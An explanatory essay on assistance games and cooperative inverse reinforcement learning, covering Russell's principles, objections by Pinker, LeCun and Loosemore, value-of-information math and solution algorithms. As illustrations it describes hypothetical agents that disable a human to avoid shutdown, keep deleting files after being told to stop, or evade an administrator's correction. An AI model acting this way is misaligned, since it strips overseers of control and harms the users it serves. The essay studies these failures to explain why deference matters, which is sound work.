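# Assistance games and why an AI unsure of its objective would ask and defer

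## The claim that a capable AI would simply ask

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The two share one reward, a number that measures how well things go from the person's point of view, but only the person knows how that number depends on what happens. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Stuart Russell, one of the researchers, later based a proposal for keeping very capable AI systems under human control on this model. He argues that a machine unsure what the person wants has reason to watch the person, ask questions and let the person switch it off.

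Many people doubt that anyone needs such a model. Suppose an office manager tells an AI assistant to clean up the firm's shared drive. She may want the loose files sorted into folders, or she may want to free up space by deleting old files. An assistant that guesses wrong could delete the only copy of the tax records. The doubters answer that a system clever enough to do serious damage would also see that "clean up" is ambiguous and check what she meant before touching anything.

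The answer combines three claims: that the AI would understand what the manager might mean, that it would care which meaning she intends, and that it would therefore ask. The AI could understand without caring, as a burglar may know that the owner wants to keep the silver. The writers people usually cite for the objection have each defended a different one of these claims.

### Who has argued it

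The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a capable AI would understand what people mean by their instructions. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he discusses familiar disaster stories, such as the AI that has the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. He calls these stories "self-refuting" because they assume a machine intelligent enough to rewire brains would misunderstand a plain instruction. He says that only in a television comedy would a robot respond to "Kill the light" by reaching for a pistol, since working out what a speaker intends in context is part of intelligence.

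Pinker does not write that the AI would ask. Nor does his argument show that an AI that understood what people want would care about it, and by his own account it could not, since the same article holds that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". He makes that point against the fear that a smart machine would want power. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he had likewise described a problem-solving AI with "no desire" to dominate anyone. But the same reasoning implies that intelligence alone would not make a machine want to do what people want. Pinker relies on the builders to supply that wish. In an interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he said that a system that pursued one goal and ignored every other would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such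 a thing and give it power.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, based his case against fears of an AI takeover entirely on what AI's builders would do. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece against those fears in the autumn of 2019, and Russell challenged it in a public comment thread. Russell described a toy problem in which an assistant's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human may switch the assistant off before it does so, and a button disables the human. The best policy is to press the button. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the assistant off with probability p, leaving the button alone yields 1 − p on average and pressing it yields 1, so any p above zero favours pressing. Zador objected that attacking people is risky, which amounts to adding a penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty exceeds p, the assistant leaves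 the human alone. Russell replied that this changed the problem without answering it.

LeCun himself replied that the danger belongs to a fantasy world where people can design super-intelligent machines and still give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Just as carmakers fit brakes, he argued, engineers would write safeguard terms into the objective, keep a way of adding new ones, and train the machine's values by interaction, much as parents teach children. On this view, people would make the AI care, and any questions would come from the people watching it. As evidence, he said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier when bad effects showed up. Russell took the same episode as proof of his own point, since a competent firm had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both readings are reasonable, but in both it was employees,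 rather than the system, who noticed the problem.

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) comes closest to claiming that the AI would ask. Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, was criticizing scenarios in which a superintelligence told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that these scenarios assume a machine that reasons from explicit goal statements and treats its conclusions as final, an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In his view, a superintelligence would know that its concepts fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it cuts its searches short for lack of time. If it replied "I don't care" when the programmers protested that the drip was a mistake, it would contradict what it knows about itself. Loosemore expected it to resolve the contradiction by redesigning itself to weigh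 as much context as possible and by putting its "checking code" in the most secure place it could find. This code compares the machine's motivations with what the programmers intended and, in his account, makes the machine stop and consult them.

Loosemore's argument doesn't assume that machines share human values, as he says himself, but it does need a step that he passes over quickly. A machine that knows its reasoning can fail has good reason to recheck its predictions and plans. To doubt its goal, it must also believe that the goal could be wrong, which requires some standard beyond the goal, such as what the programmers intended. In Loosemore's story, that standard comes from checking code that somebody wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Loosemore's main target, had warned that even this might fail, because a machine whose goal is to satisfy the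 programmers could rewire them. Loosemore fairly replies that a machine ordered to check first would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He later became slightly more cautious. In the abstract of the 2014 paper, the machine modifies itself "to make itself safe", while in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* he says only that it would become "(probably) safer".

### An agent with a fixed objective

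During the 2019 exchange, Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that do not share our values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, because the ordinary way of designing AI, which he calls the standard model, assumes that the objective is fixed and known.

It begins with a definition of intelligence. A machine is intelligent, on the account of Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. The idea descends from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given, and economists use it too. In its usual mathematical form it has these parts:

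- a set of states s, the ways the world can be (which files sit on the drive, who owns them);
- a set of actions a (move, delete, send a message), with probabilities for the state that each action leads to;
- a reward R(s, a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The agent looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. Usually it cannot see the whole state, so it assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the state and updates them by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that a folder is a spare copy. It then finds another folder of the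 same size, which it would expect to find 80% of the time if the first is a copy and 10% of the time if not. The weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for a copy and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for not a copy, so the probability of a copy rises to 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%.

The assistant can learn about everything in this setup except its reward function, R. If it gets one point per gigabyte freed, it will form excellent beliefs about folders, owners and backups. When the manager writes, "Stop, those are the tax records!", the assistant learns that she is upset and will probably revoke its access within the minute. It learns nothing about whether freeing gigabytes was the right thing to do, because it has no belief about that for the message to change. If deletions still earn points, the sensible response is to delete faster. An objective is fixed in this sense when the agent takes it as given and does not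 treat it as evidence about anything further. Such an agent may read human intentions well, as Pinker expects, and use what it learns to predict people.

Making the assistant uncertain about its goal does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose it assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ, the reward parameter that determines what the manager wants. If nothing it could ever observe would tell it more about θ, it may as well maximise the probability-weighted average of the rewards, which is again a fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell notes that this averaging is invalid once further evidence about the true objective can arrive. He says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that people continue to provide the machine with information about their preferences while it runs.

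### Asking, deferring, obeying and accepting correction

"It would ask" also tends to stand in for several kinds of good behaviour at once. The shared drive pulls them apart.

Clarification-seeking means asking what someone wants before acting on an ambiguous instruction. For example, an assistant might ask a manager whether they need more space or better order, and whether it may delete things.

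Deference means leaving a decision to the human, including the decision to switch the assistant off. A deferring assistant asked to clean up files might list four hundred it thinks are worthless and wait for the user's approval before deleting them, even if it understands what "clean up" means and has nothing to ask.

Obedience means carrying out an order as given, whether or not it serves what the user wants. If she says to delete everything older than two years, an obedient assistant deletes the seven-year-old lease she will need in March. It has no reason to ask first, because the order is clear.

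Corrigibility means not resisting correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for the system. If the administrator cuts off the assistant's access halfway through the job or rewrites its instructions, a corrigible assistant does not hide a spare password or restart itself from another machine. It may still have done serious damage before the administrator stepped in.

Any one of these can occur without the others. An assistant could ask ten careful questions, form a firm view of what the manager wants, and then block her when she tries to stop it, because it thinks stopping it would go against her own wishes. Another could wipe the drive without asking and then accept every repair. So even a sound argument that an intelligent AI would ask doesn't show that it would stop when told to, and stopping matters more for the dangers Russell has in mind. He hopes that the machine's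 uncertainty about what people want will lead it to do both.

### Russell's three principles

Russell set out the proposal in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as three principles. He addresses them to developers and does not mean them as rules for a machine to look up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives them in this form:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The machine has no interests of its own, not even in survival. Russell told 80,000 Hours that Isaac Asimov's law requiring robots to protect themselves is therefore unnecessary. A machine that is useful to people already has a reason to stay in working order.
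2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." This is the break with the standard model, and the word "initially" matters, because what happens after the machine has learned a great deal is a problem in its own right.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Behaviour covers choices, orders, complaints and a hand reaching for the plug.

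Under these principles, an order is evidence about θ. Suppose that, before the order, the assistant gives a 70% probability to the manager wanting order on the drive and 30% to her wanting space. Suppose also that someone who wants order would say "clean up" three times in ten, and someone who wants space six times in ten. Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.21 and 0.18, or about 54% against 46%. The assistant is now nearly undecided, and one of the two readings involves deletions that it may be unable to reverse. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* has a similar case, in which an AI is ordered to make paperclips. The AI thinks its owner most likely wants it to bend the metal rod at hand, but gives a small probability to the owner wanting the whole world converted. It asks before going on, because a wrong guess would take it further from its goal. When its owner lunges for the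 switch, the AI treats this as evidence that it is doing something wrong and lets itself be switched off.

Russell says, in a passage of the book that AI and Faith quotes, that a machine that assumes it knows the true objective perfectly "will never ask whether some course of action is OK". The standard model supports this, within limits, because a question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the asker does. An assistant rewarded for each gigabyte it frees may well ask the manager for a password or the location of the archive, since the answers help it free space. It has no reason to ask whether it should free space, because asking takes a little time and no reply could change which action scores highest.

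The principles leave a great deal undone because they depend entirely on machines working out what people really prefer. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) notes that people have been trying to work this out for some time. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave Russell's group more limited credit, for clarifying what behaviour to aim at.

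Russell has described a machine that is certain of its objective, so the objectors can still reply that no truly intelligent machine would be so certain, especially about an instruction as loose as "clean up". The dispute is then about whether intelligence alone would make a machine doubt its objective and ask, or whether someone has to build in that doubt.

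## When a question is worth asking

An assistant that is unsure of its objective has reason to ask about it only if the answer is worth more than the trouble of getting it. Decision theorists measure that worth as the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing now.

Suppose the office manager's assistant finds a folder of old project files on the shared drive. It thinks there is an 80% chance that she would be glad to have the folder deleted, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 20% chance that she still needs it, in which case deleting it would be worth −30. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Deleting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so an assistant that cannot ask should delete. An assistant that can ask, and gets a truthful answer, deletes only when she says yes. It gets 10 in 80%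 of cases and 0 in the rest, or 8 on average. Asking is therefore worth up to 6, all of it from the 20% of cases in which asking prevents the loss of a folder she needs.

The question is worth less when the assistant is nearly certain. At 99%, deleting at once is worth 9.9 − 0.3 = 9.6 and asking first is worth 9.9, so the question is worth only 0.3. More doubt does not always make the question worth more, though. At 50%, deleting at once would be worth −10, so the assistant would leave the folder alone if it couldn't ask. The question is then worth 5, because it lets the assistant delete the folder if she wants it gone. If p is the probability that she does, the question is worth the smaller of 10p and 30(1 − p). This peaks at 7.5 when p is 75%, where deleting at once and doing nothing are worth the same.

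The value of asking depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If the folder held the tax records and deleting it by mistake did 3,000 units of harm instead of 30, an assistant 99% sure that she wanted it gone would expect a loss of about 20 from deleting it. If it couldn't ask, it would do nothing, so asking would be worth 9.9.

### Why free information never lowers expected utility

Whatever numbers go into the example, an agent can expect to do at least as well by asking as by not asking. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in response to a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Ayer had asked why someone betting on a racehorse should prefer a probability based on everything she knows about the race to one based only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding, since each follows correctly from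 its own evidence. Good answered that a rational agent can never expect to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses, and can often expect to do better.

The proof compares two ways of handling the same numbers. For each action a and each possible answer k, let f(a, k) be the reward from a in the cases where the answer is k, multiplied by the probability of those cases. In symbols, f(a, k) is the sum over θ of P(θ) × P(k | θ) × R(a, θ). For the folder, f takes these values:

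| | She says yes | She says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × (−30) = −6 | 2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action for each answer | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An agent that chooses now has to pick one row, so it adds up each row and takes the larger total, 2. An agent that asks first can pick the best entry in each column and then add, which gives 8. In general,

Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k).

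The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has heard the answer can still do whatever it would have done without asking. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides are equal only if every answer leads to the same choice or the agent is already certain what the answer will be.

Good's result holds for an ideal Bayesian agent, one that updates by Bayes' rule, then takes the best action, and knows in advance that it will do both. Asking must also carry no penalty and leave the situation unchanged. The gain is an expected value under the agent's own probabilities, so a particular answer can still mislead it.

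Others reached similar results before Good. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s and left unpublished, proves that free information is worth having in expectation. The Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

### Uncertainty without a link to the human

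The theorem applies to any ideal Bayesian agent, including one rewarded by the gigabyte, so it doesn't by itself imply that an intelligent machine would ask what the manager wants. That depends on how the machine's reward relates to her wishes and whether it can learn what they are.

An agent that is unsure of the reward but can never learn more about it behaves exactly as if the reward were the average, so uncertainty alone doesn't give it a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this result as well known. The expected reward of an action is the sum of P(θ) × R(a, θ) over all values of θ. If P(θ) never changes, this sum is a fixed number for each state and action, and the agent ranks its plans by those numbers at every step. For the folder, the number is 2.

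Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, rely on the same fact in a program that advises patients. The program finds the best plan on what it knows so far by using the average of the utilities the patient might assign to each outcome. How widely those utilities spread around the average affects only what is worth finding out.

An assistant gains nothing from hearing the manager's replies if it treats them as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this case by replacing the human's decision with a random event that allows the action with some fixed probability, regardless of what the action is worth. If the manager's reply were a coin toss and the assistant had to abide by it, waiting for her would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, while deleting at once would be worth 2. An assistant that saw her this way would treat a "no" as an obstacle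 and learn nothing from it about the folder.

Three assistants facing the same folder would then behave as follows, if the 80% estimate is right:

| Assistant | What it takes deletion to be worth | Deleting now | Asking first | What it does | Average result for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | +10, for certain | 10 | 10, less the cost of asking | Deletes | 2 |
| Uncertain, no link to the human | +10 or −30, with no way to learn which | 2 | 2, less the cost of asking | Deletes | 2 |
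| Uncertain, linked to the human | +10 or −30, and her answer tells which | 2 | 8, less the cost of asking | Asks | 8, less the cost of asking |

At other odds, the uncertain assistant with no link to the human behaves differently from the fixed one. If the chance that she wants the folder gone falls to 70%, the average value of deleting it becomes −2, so the uncertain assistant leaves the folder alone while the fixed one still deletes it. Uncertainty alone can therefore make a machine more cautious. But a fixed objective that assigned −2 to deletion would produce the same caution, and neither machine would ever ask her what she wants.

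A question to the manager is worth asking only if her answer is evidence about what she wants and what she wants determines the assistant's reward. Pinker's argument that a capable machine would understand people concerns only the first condition.

### Four conditions for asking

Questions have a cost, even if only a few seconds of someone's attention. If c is that cost, the assistant should ask when

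Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) − maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k) > c.

For a question about what the human wants, four things have to be true:

1. The objective is uncertain. If the assistant gives one value of θ a probability of 1, every other value has a probability of 0. Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by something, so no answer can revive it.
2. The human's answer bears on the objective. Some answer must be likelier under one value of θ than under another, or the probabilities after the answer will equal those before it.
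3. The answer could change the action. If one action is best whatever the human says, the two sums are equal and the gain is 0.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

The inequality covers all the conditions, because an answer can't change the action unless it changes the assistant's beliefs, and it can't change beliefs that are already certain. It is still useful to separate the conditions because they fail for different reasons. If a designer fixes the objective, the assistant has no uncertainty about it, and no later calculation can restore that uncertainty. A more capable machine should be better at judging whether an answer could change the action and whether the gain outweighs the burden of asking.

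Unreliable answers can make asking pointless, even when the assistant is uncertain of the objective and the human knows something about it. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives each question a fixed chance of a mistaken yes and a mistaken no. Suppose the manager sometimes confuses one folder with another. If she answers correctly 90% of the time, asking is worth 6.6, and the gain over not asking is 4.6 instead of 6. If she answers correctly only 55% of the time, a "no" lowers the assistant's estimate that she wants the folder gone from 80% to about 77%. Deleting is the better choice above 75%, so the assistant would delete the folder anyway. It therefore gains nothing by asking, and if made to ask, it would override her reply even if it reasoned perfectly and shared her goals.

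Whether a question is worth asking depends on the penalty for asking and on how sure the assistant is. If the penalty is 1, the assistant should leave the folder alone when it is less than 10% sure that the manager wants it gone, ask when it is between 10% and about 97% sure, and delete without asking above that. At 99% it deletes, and one time in a hundred it destroys a folder she needs. By the assistant's calculation, deleting is still the right choice, because 99 needless questions would have been worse for her than losing the folder.

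Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this reasoning in an email assistant called LookOut, described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility. The thresholds between these options changed with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, so LookOut should need a higher probability before acting. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves. If the user didn't answer its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

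### Machines that asked before assistance games

Chajewska and colleagues worked on a harder problem, because their program had to learn what a patient wanted from scratch. Their main example was prenatal testing, which can detect Down's syndrome but raises the risk of miscarriage. Clinicians had often assumed that everybody had the same values, and so advised all women over 35 to have a test. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the risks. Their model had more than 70 possible outcomes, far too many to ask her about one by one.

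So the program began with a probability distribution over utilities, which could come from earlier patients, and found the plan that was best on average. It then asked the question with the highest value of information. Each question offered a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst outcomes. After each answer, the program updated its probabilities and found the best plan again. It stopped once the expected loss from its current advice fell below a set limit.

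This method, known as preference elicitation, can stop too soon if it evaluates one question at a time. Suppose that the accountant and the lawyer each have a separate 50% chance of needing the folder, and that deleting it is worth +10 if neither does and −30 otherwise. If the accountant doesn't need it, deleting is still worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10, so the assistant leaves the folder alone whatever she says. Asking only her is therefore worth nothing, and the same is true of asking only the lawyer. Asking both is worth 2.5, because a quarter of the time neither needs the folder, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead won't ask either of them. Boutilier addressed this by treating the whole conversation as a single decision problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the user's utilities are the part of the state that the system can't observe.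 In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) find that Horvitz's approach is short-sighted in the same way, because it counts only immediate gains and losses.

These programs were not very intelligent by today's standards, but they still asked users questions. Their designers had made them uncertain about what the user wanted, specified how the user's answers should change their estimate of it, and set a penalty for each question.

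People also reveal what they want without answering questions. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that shares a person's reward and can see everything the person does, but has to infer the person's goal from those actions. In one test, a user clicked through a computer's directories towards a folder, and the assistant guessed the destination and offered shortcuts. It could also do nothing when it had no good guess. In all three test settings, two of which were computer games, the assistant substantially reduced the user's work.

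Fern and colleagues assume that the person follows a fixed rule for choosing actions, good or bad, and that the assistant learns this rule and adapts to it. A real user who knows that an assistant is watching may behave differently. She might open a folder she doesn't need, just to show the assistant which project she is working on. Gori and colleagues argue that an assistant can make sense of such an action only if it models the user as a second decision-maker who may act purely to teach it.

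## The assistance game

The assistance game treats the person as a second decision-maker of this kind. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it for a "human" and a "robot", where the robot is any machine that acts on the human's behalf. The office manager and her assistant fit the definition as follows.

| Element | Meaning | On the shared drive |
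|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Which files exist, where they sit, who owns them |
| A_H | The human's actions | Give an order, open a folder, answer a question |
| A_A | The assistant's actions | Move a file, delete it, ask the manager something, wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A deleted file is gone unless someone has a backup |
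| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | She wants order, or she wants space |
| R(s, h, a; θ) | The shared reward for human action h and assistant action a in state s | +10 or −30 for deleting the old project folder |
| P₀ | The prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and value of θ | 70% order, 30% space |
| γ | The discount factor | How much less a tidy drive next month counts than one today |

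The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀ and see the starting state, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose an action, receive the same reward, and see what the other did. The world then moves to its next state, while θ stays the same.

The assistant receives the reward without seeing it, because its policy can depend only on past states and actions. If it could see a running score, it could delete a few files and check whether the score went up, and it would need the manager much less. A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

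### Why nobody has to write in teaching or learning

The shared reward gives the assistant a reason to ask questions and the human a reason to answer them, without a separate bonus for either in the definition. Suppose the manager opens a folder she doesn't need, to point the assistant to her current project. If the wasted time lowers her reward by 1 and the assistant's better work later raises it by 8, she gains 7, because the assistant's results are part of her reward. Asking is one of the actions in A_A, so the assistant will likewise ask any question that raises the shared reward overall.

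The shared reward also limits how much the manager teaches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in research on optimal teaching, efficient learning is the objective. In an assistance game, the manager stops explaining once the time and effort of explaining further would outweigh the improvement in the work.

Economists study a related problem in which an employer (the principal) designs incentives for an employee (the agent) who has desires of his own. The assistant in an assistance game has no desires of its own, so it would act against the manager's interest only because it doesn't know what she wants. That is a strong assumption, since somebody must first build a machine whose reward is the manager's, and the definition doesn't explain how.

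### Watching an expert

The game's original name refers to an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function, whereas IRL looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. An IRL program might infer from hours of driving how much the driver cares about speed, comfort and distance from other cars. Russell had worked on IRL since 1998. It suggests a simple way to give a machine the right goal, which is to have it observe people, infer their reward function and act on it.

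Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this plan. The first is that the machine would adopt the human's reward as its own. A machine that watches someone make coffee every morning would learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. In the assistance game, the assistant instead aims throughout to maximise the person's reward, whatever θ turns out to be, and revises only its beliefs about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call even this aim fixed, and it is in the sense that a designer has to build it in and the assistant does not reason about whether it should serve her.

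The other flaw is harder to repair. IRL assumes that the person does the task as well as she can, as if nobody were watching. But watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn, because the learner never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do when someone has left the pot on the hotplate. A good teacher would stop to explain these things, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, but an IRL program can only watch.

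If the human acts as though she were alone, the assistant's best response is to infer θ from her behaviour by IRL and then act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game about office supplies to prove that she can often do better by acting differently.

### Paperclips and staples

The human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant doesn't know θ and starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human moves once and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and then moves once. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

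A human working alone would make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, which gives a reward of 2θ, and two staples if θ is below 0.5. One of each is always worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1, so she would make that choice only if θ were exactly 0.5, when all three choices are worth the same.

The assistant has no later chance to learn, so it acts as if θ were equal to m, the average of the values it still thinks possible. Then 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50. The assistant should therefore make 90 paperclips when m is above 5/9 (about 0.556), 90 staples when m is below 4/9 (about 0.444), and 50 of each when m is between the two.

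Suppose the assistant assumes that she chooses as if she were alone. If it sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, takes the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The human, knowing this, faces three possible totals:

| She makes | The assistant makes | Total reward |
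|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each is better than making two paperclips when 92θ is less than 51, or θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). It is better than making two staples when 92(1 − θ) is less than 51, or θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). Between these values she should make one of each, although she would almost never do so if she were working alone.

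At θ = 0.49, for instance, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, if she were alone. If she did the same with the assistant, it would follow with 90 more, worth 45.9. If she made one of each instead, she would give up 0.02 on her own turn, but the assistant's output would be worth 50.

The assistant's best replies stay the same once it knows that she is choosing like this. If she chooses one of each, θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. The average is still 0.5, so 50 of each is still best. If she chooses two paperclips, θ is above 0.554 and averages about 0.78, so 90 paperclips are still best. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

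The improvement is small on average. If the human acts as though she were alone, the pair can expect 69. In the equilibrium they can expect about 69.27, and if the assistant could see θ, they would get about 69.28. The example shows that ignoring the assistant is not generally the best way to teach it, and that a single well-chosen action can convey nearly everything the assistant needs, though it doesn't show how much teaching would help in other games.

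Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a larger case. A human steered a robot across a grid for half the available time, and the robot then collected reward on its own from a random starting square. A human who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A human who chose her route to teach also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and performed better after the teaching routes. It learned most when it expected the human to make some mistakes. It learned nothing if it expected her to act at random. If it expected her to act perfectly, it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that led to the same route.

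### What it costs to solve the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the best pair of policies is easier to compute in an assistance game than in the general case, where two players cooperate and each knows things the other doesn't. In the general case, each player has to reason about what the other has seen, and the known methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

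Their proof replaces the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make two paperclips if θ is above 0.554, one of each if it is between 0.446 and 0.554, and two staples otherwise". The human applies the rule to the θ that only she knows, and the coordinator updates its beliefs after seeing what she does. The result is a POMDP, a problem with a single decision-maker and a hidden quantity, which Boutilier also used for preference elicitation. The assistant can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history.

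The number of rules makes this difficult. If the human has three actions and θ can take ten values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. The coordinator must consider each rule with each assistant action, so if the assistant also has three actions, there are 177,147 combinations at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed most of this work in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a method that plans backwards from the end of the game. Any plan for the assistant specifies how it will respond to each action the human might take. Because the human knows θ, the method can calculate her best action under that plan for each value of θ and discard every other rule for choosing her actions. The coordinator then chooses only among the assistant's three actions, and the answer is still optimal.

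Malik and colleagues tested the new method on a cooking game in which a human and a robot prepare ingredients together and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the old method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, roughly 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one handled six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Approximate versions of the new method solved a game with about ten billion states. They describe this as far from the real world, where states and actions are continuous and have many dimensions.

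No method is likely to be fast for every assistance game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that the players repeat over many rounds. In each round the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the round's reward, which it does not see in the 2016 game. The two players start with no common language, so they must work out over time what the human's actions mean.

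Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning procedures for both players. Over many rounds, these guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee a higher fraction in every game, even if one planner controls both players, unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists believe.

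The result concerns the worst case, and an assistant can ask useful questions without playing perfectly. Horvitz's LookOut did so in the 1990s with a simple classifier and two thresholds. But the result means that more intelligence wouldn't make the general problem easy, even for a machine that fully shares the human's reward.

### Teaching and reading between the lines

In the paperclip game, the assistant reaches the right conclusion whether it believes the human is acting alone or teaching it, but in many games the two beliefs lead to different conclusions. A literal assistant assumes that the human acts as if it weren't there. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to teach the assistant, and a pragmatic assistant interprets them with that in mind. People do the same in conversation. If someone says that "some of the files are backed up", the listener infers that others are not,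 because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built these habits into the game, and allowed the human to make mistakes. Their human is noisily rational, which means that she errs more often when little is at stake. She picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is how well the team can expect to do after the action and β is the amount of noise. At β = 0 she always picks the best action, and as β grows her choices become random. (Fisac and colleagues use the inverse of this number.)

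In one of their examples, the human wants soup and the robot begins by believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A literal robot learns too little from this and helps to make the wrong meal. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, and concludes that she wants soup. Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes:

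| Human's noise (β) | Human ignores the robot's need to learn, robot reads literally | Human teaches, robot reads pragmatically |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 1 | 24% | 29% |

Teaching helps most when the human is fairly reliable. A very noisy human can't send a clear signal however the robot reads her.

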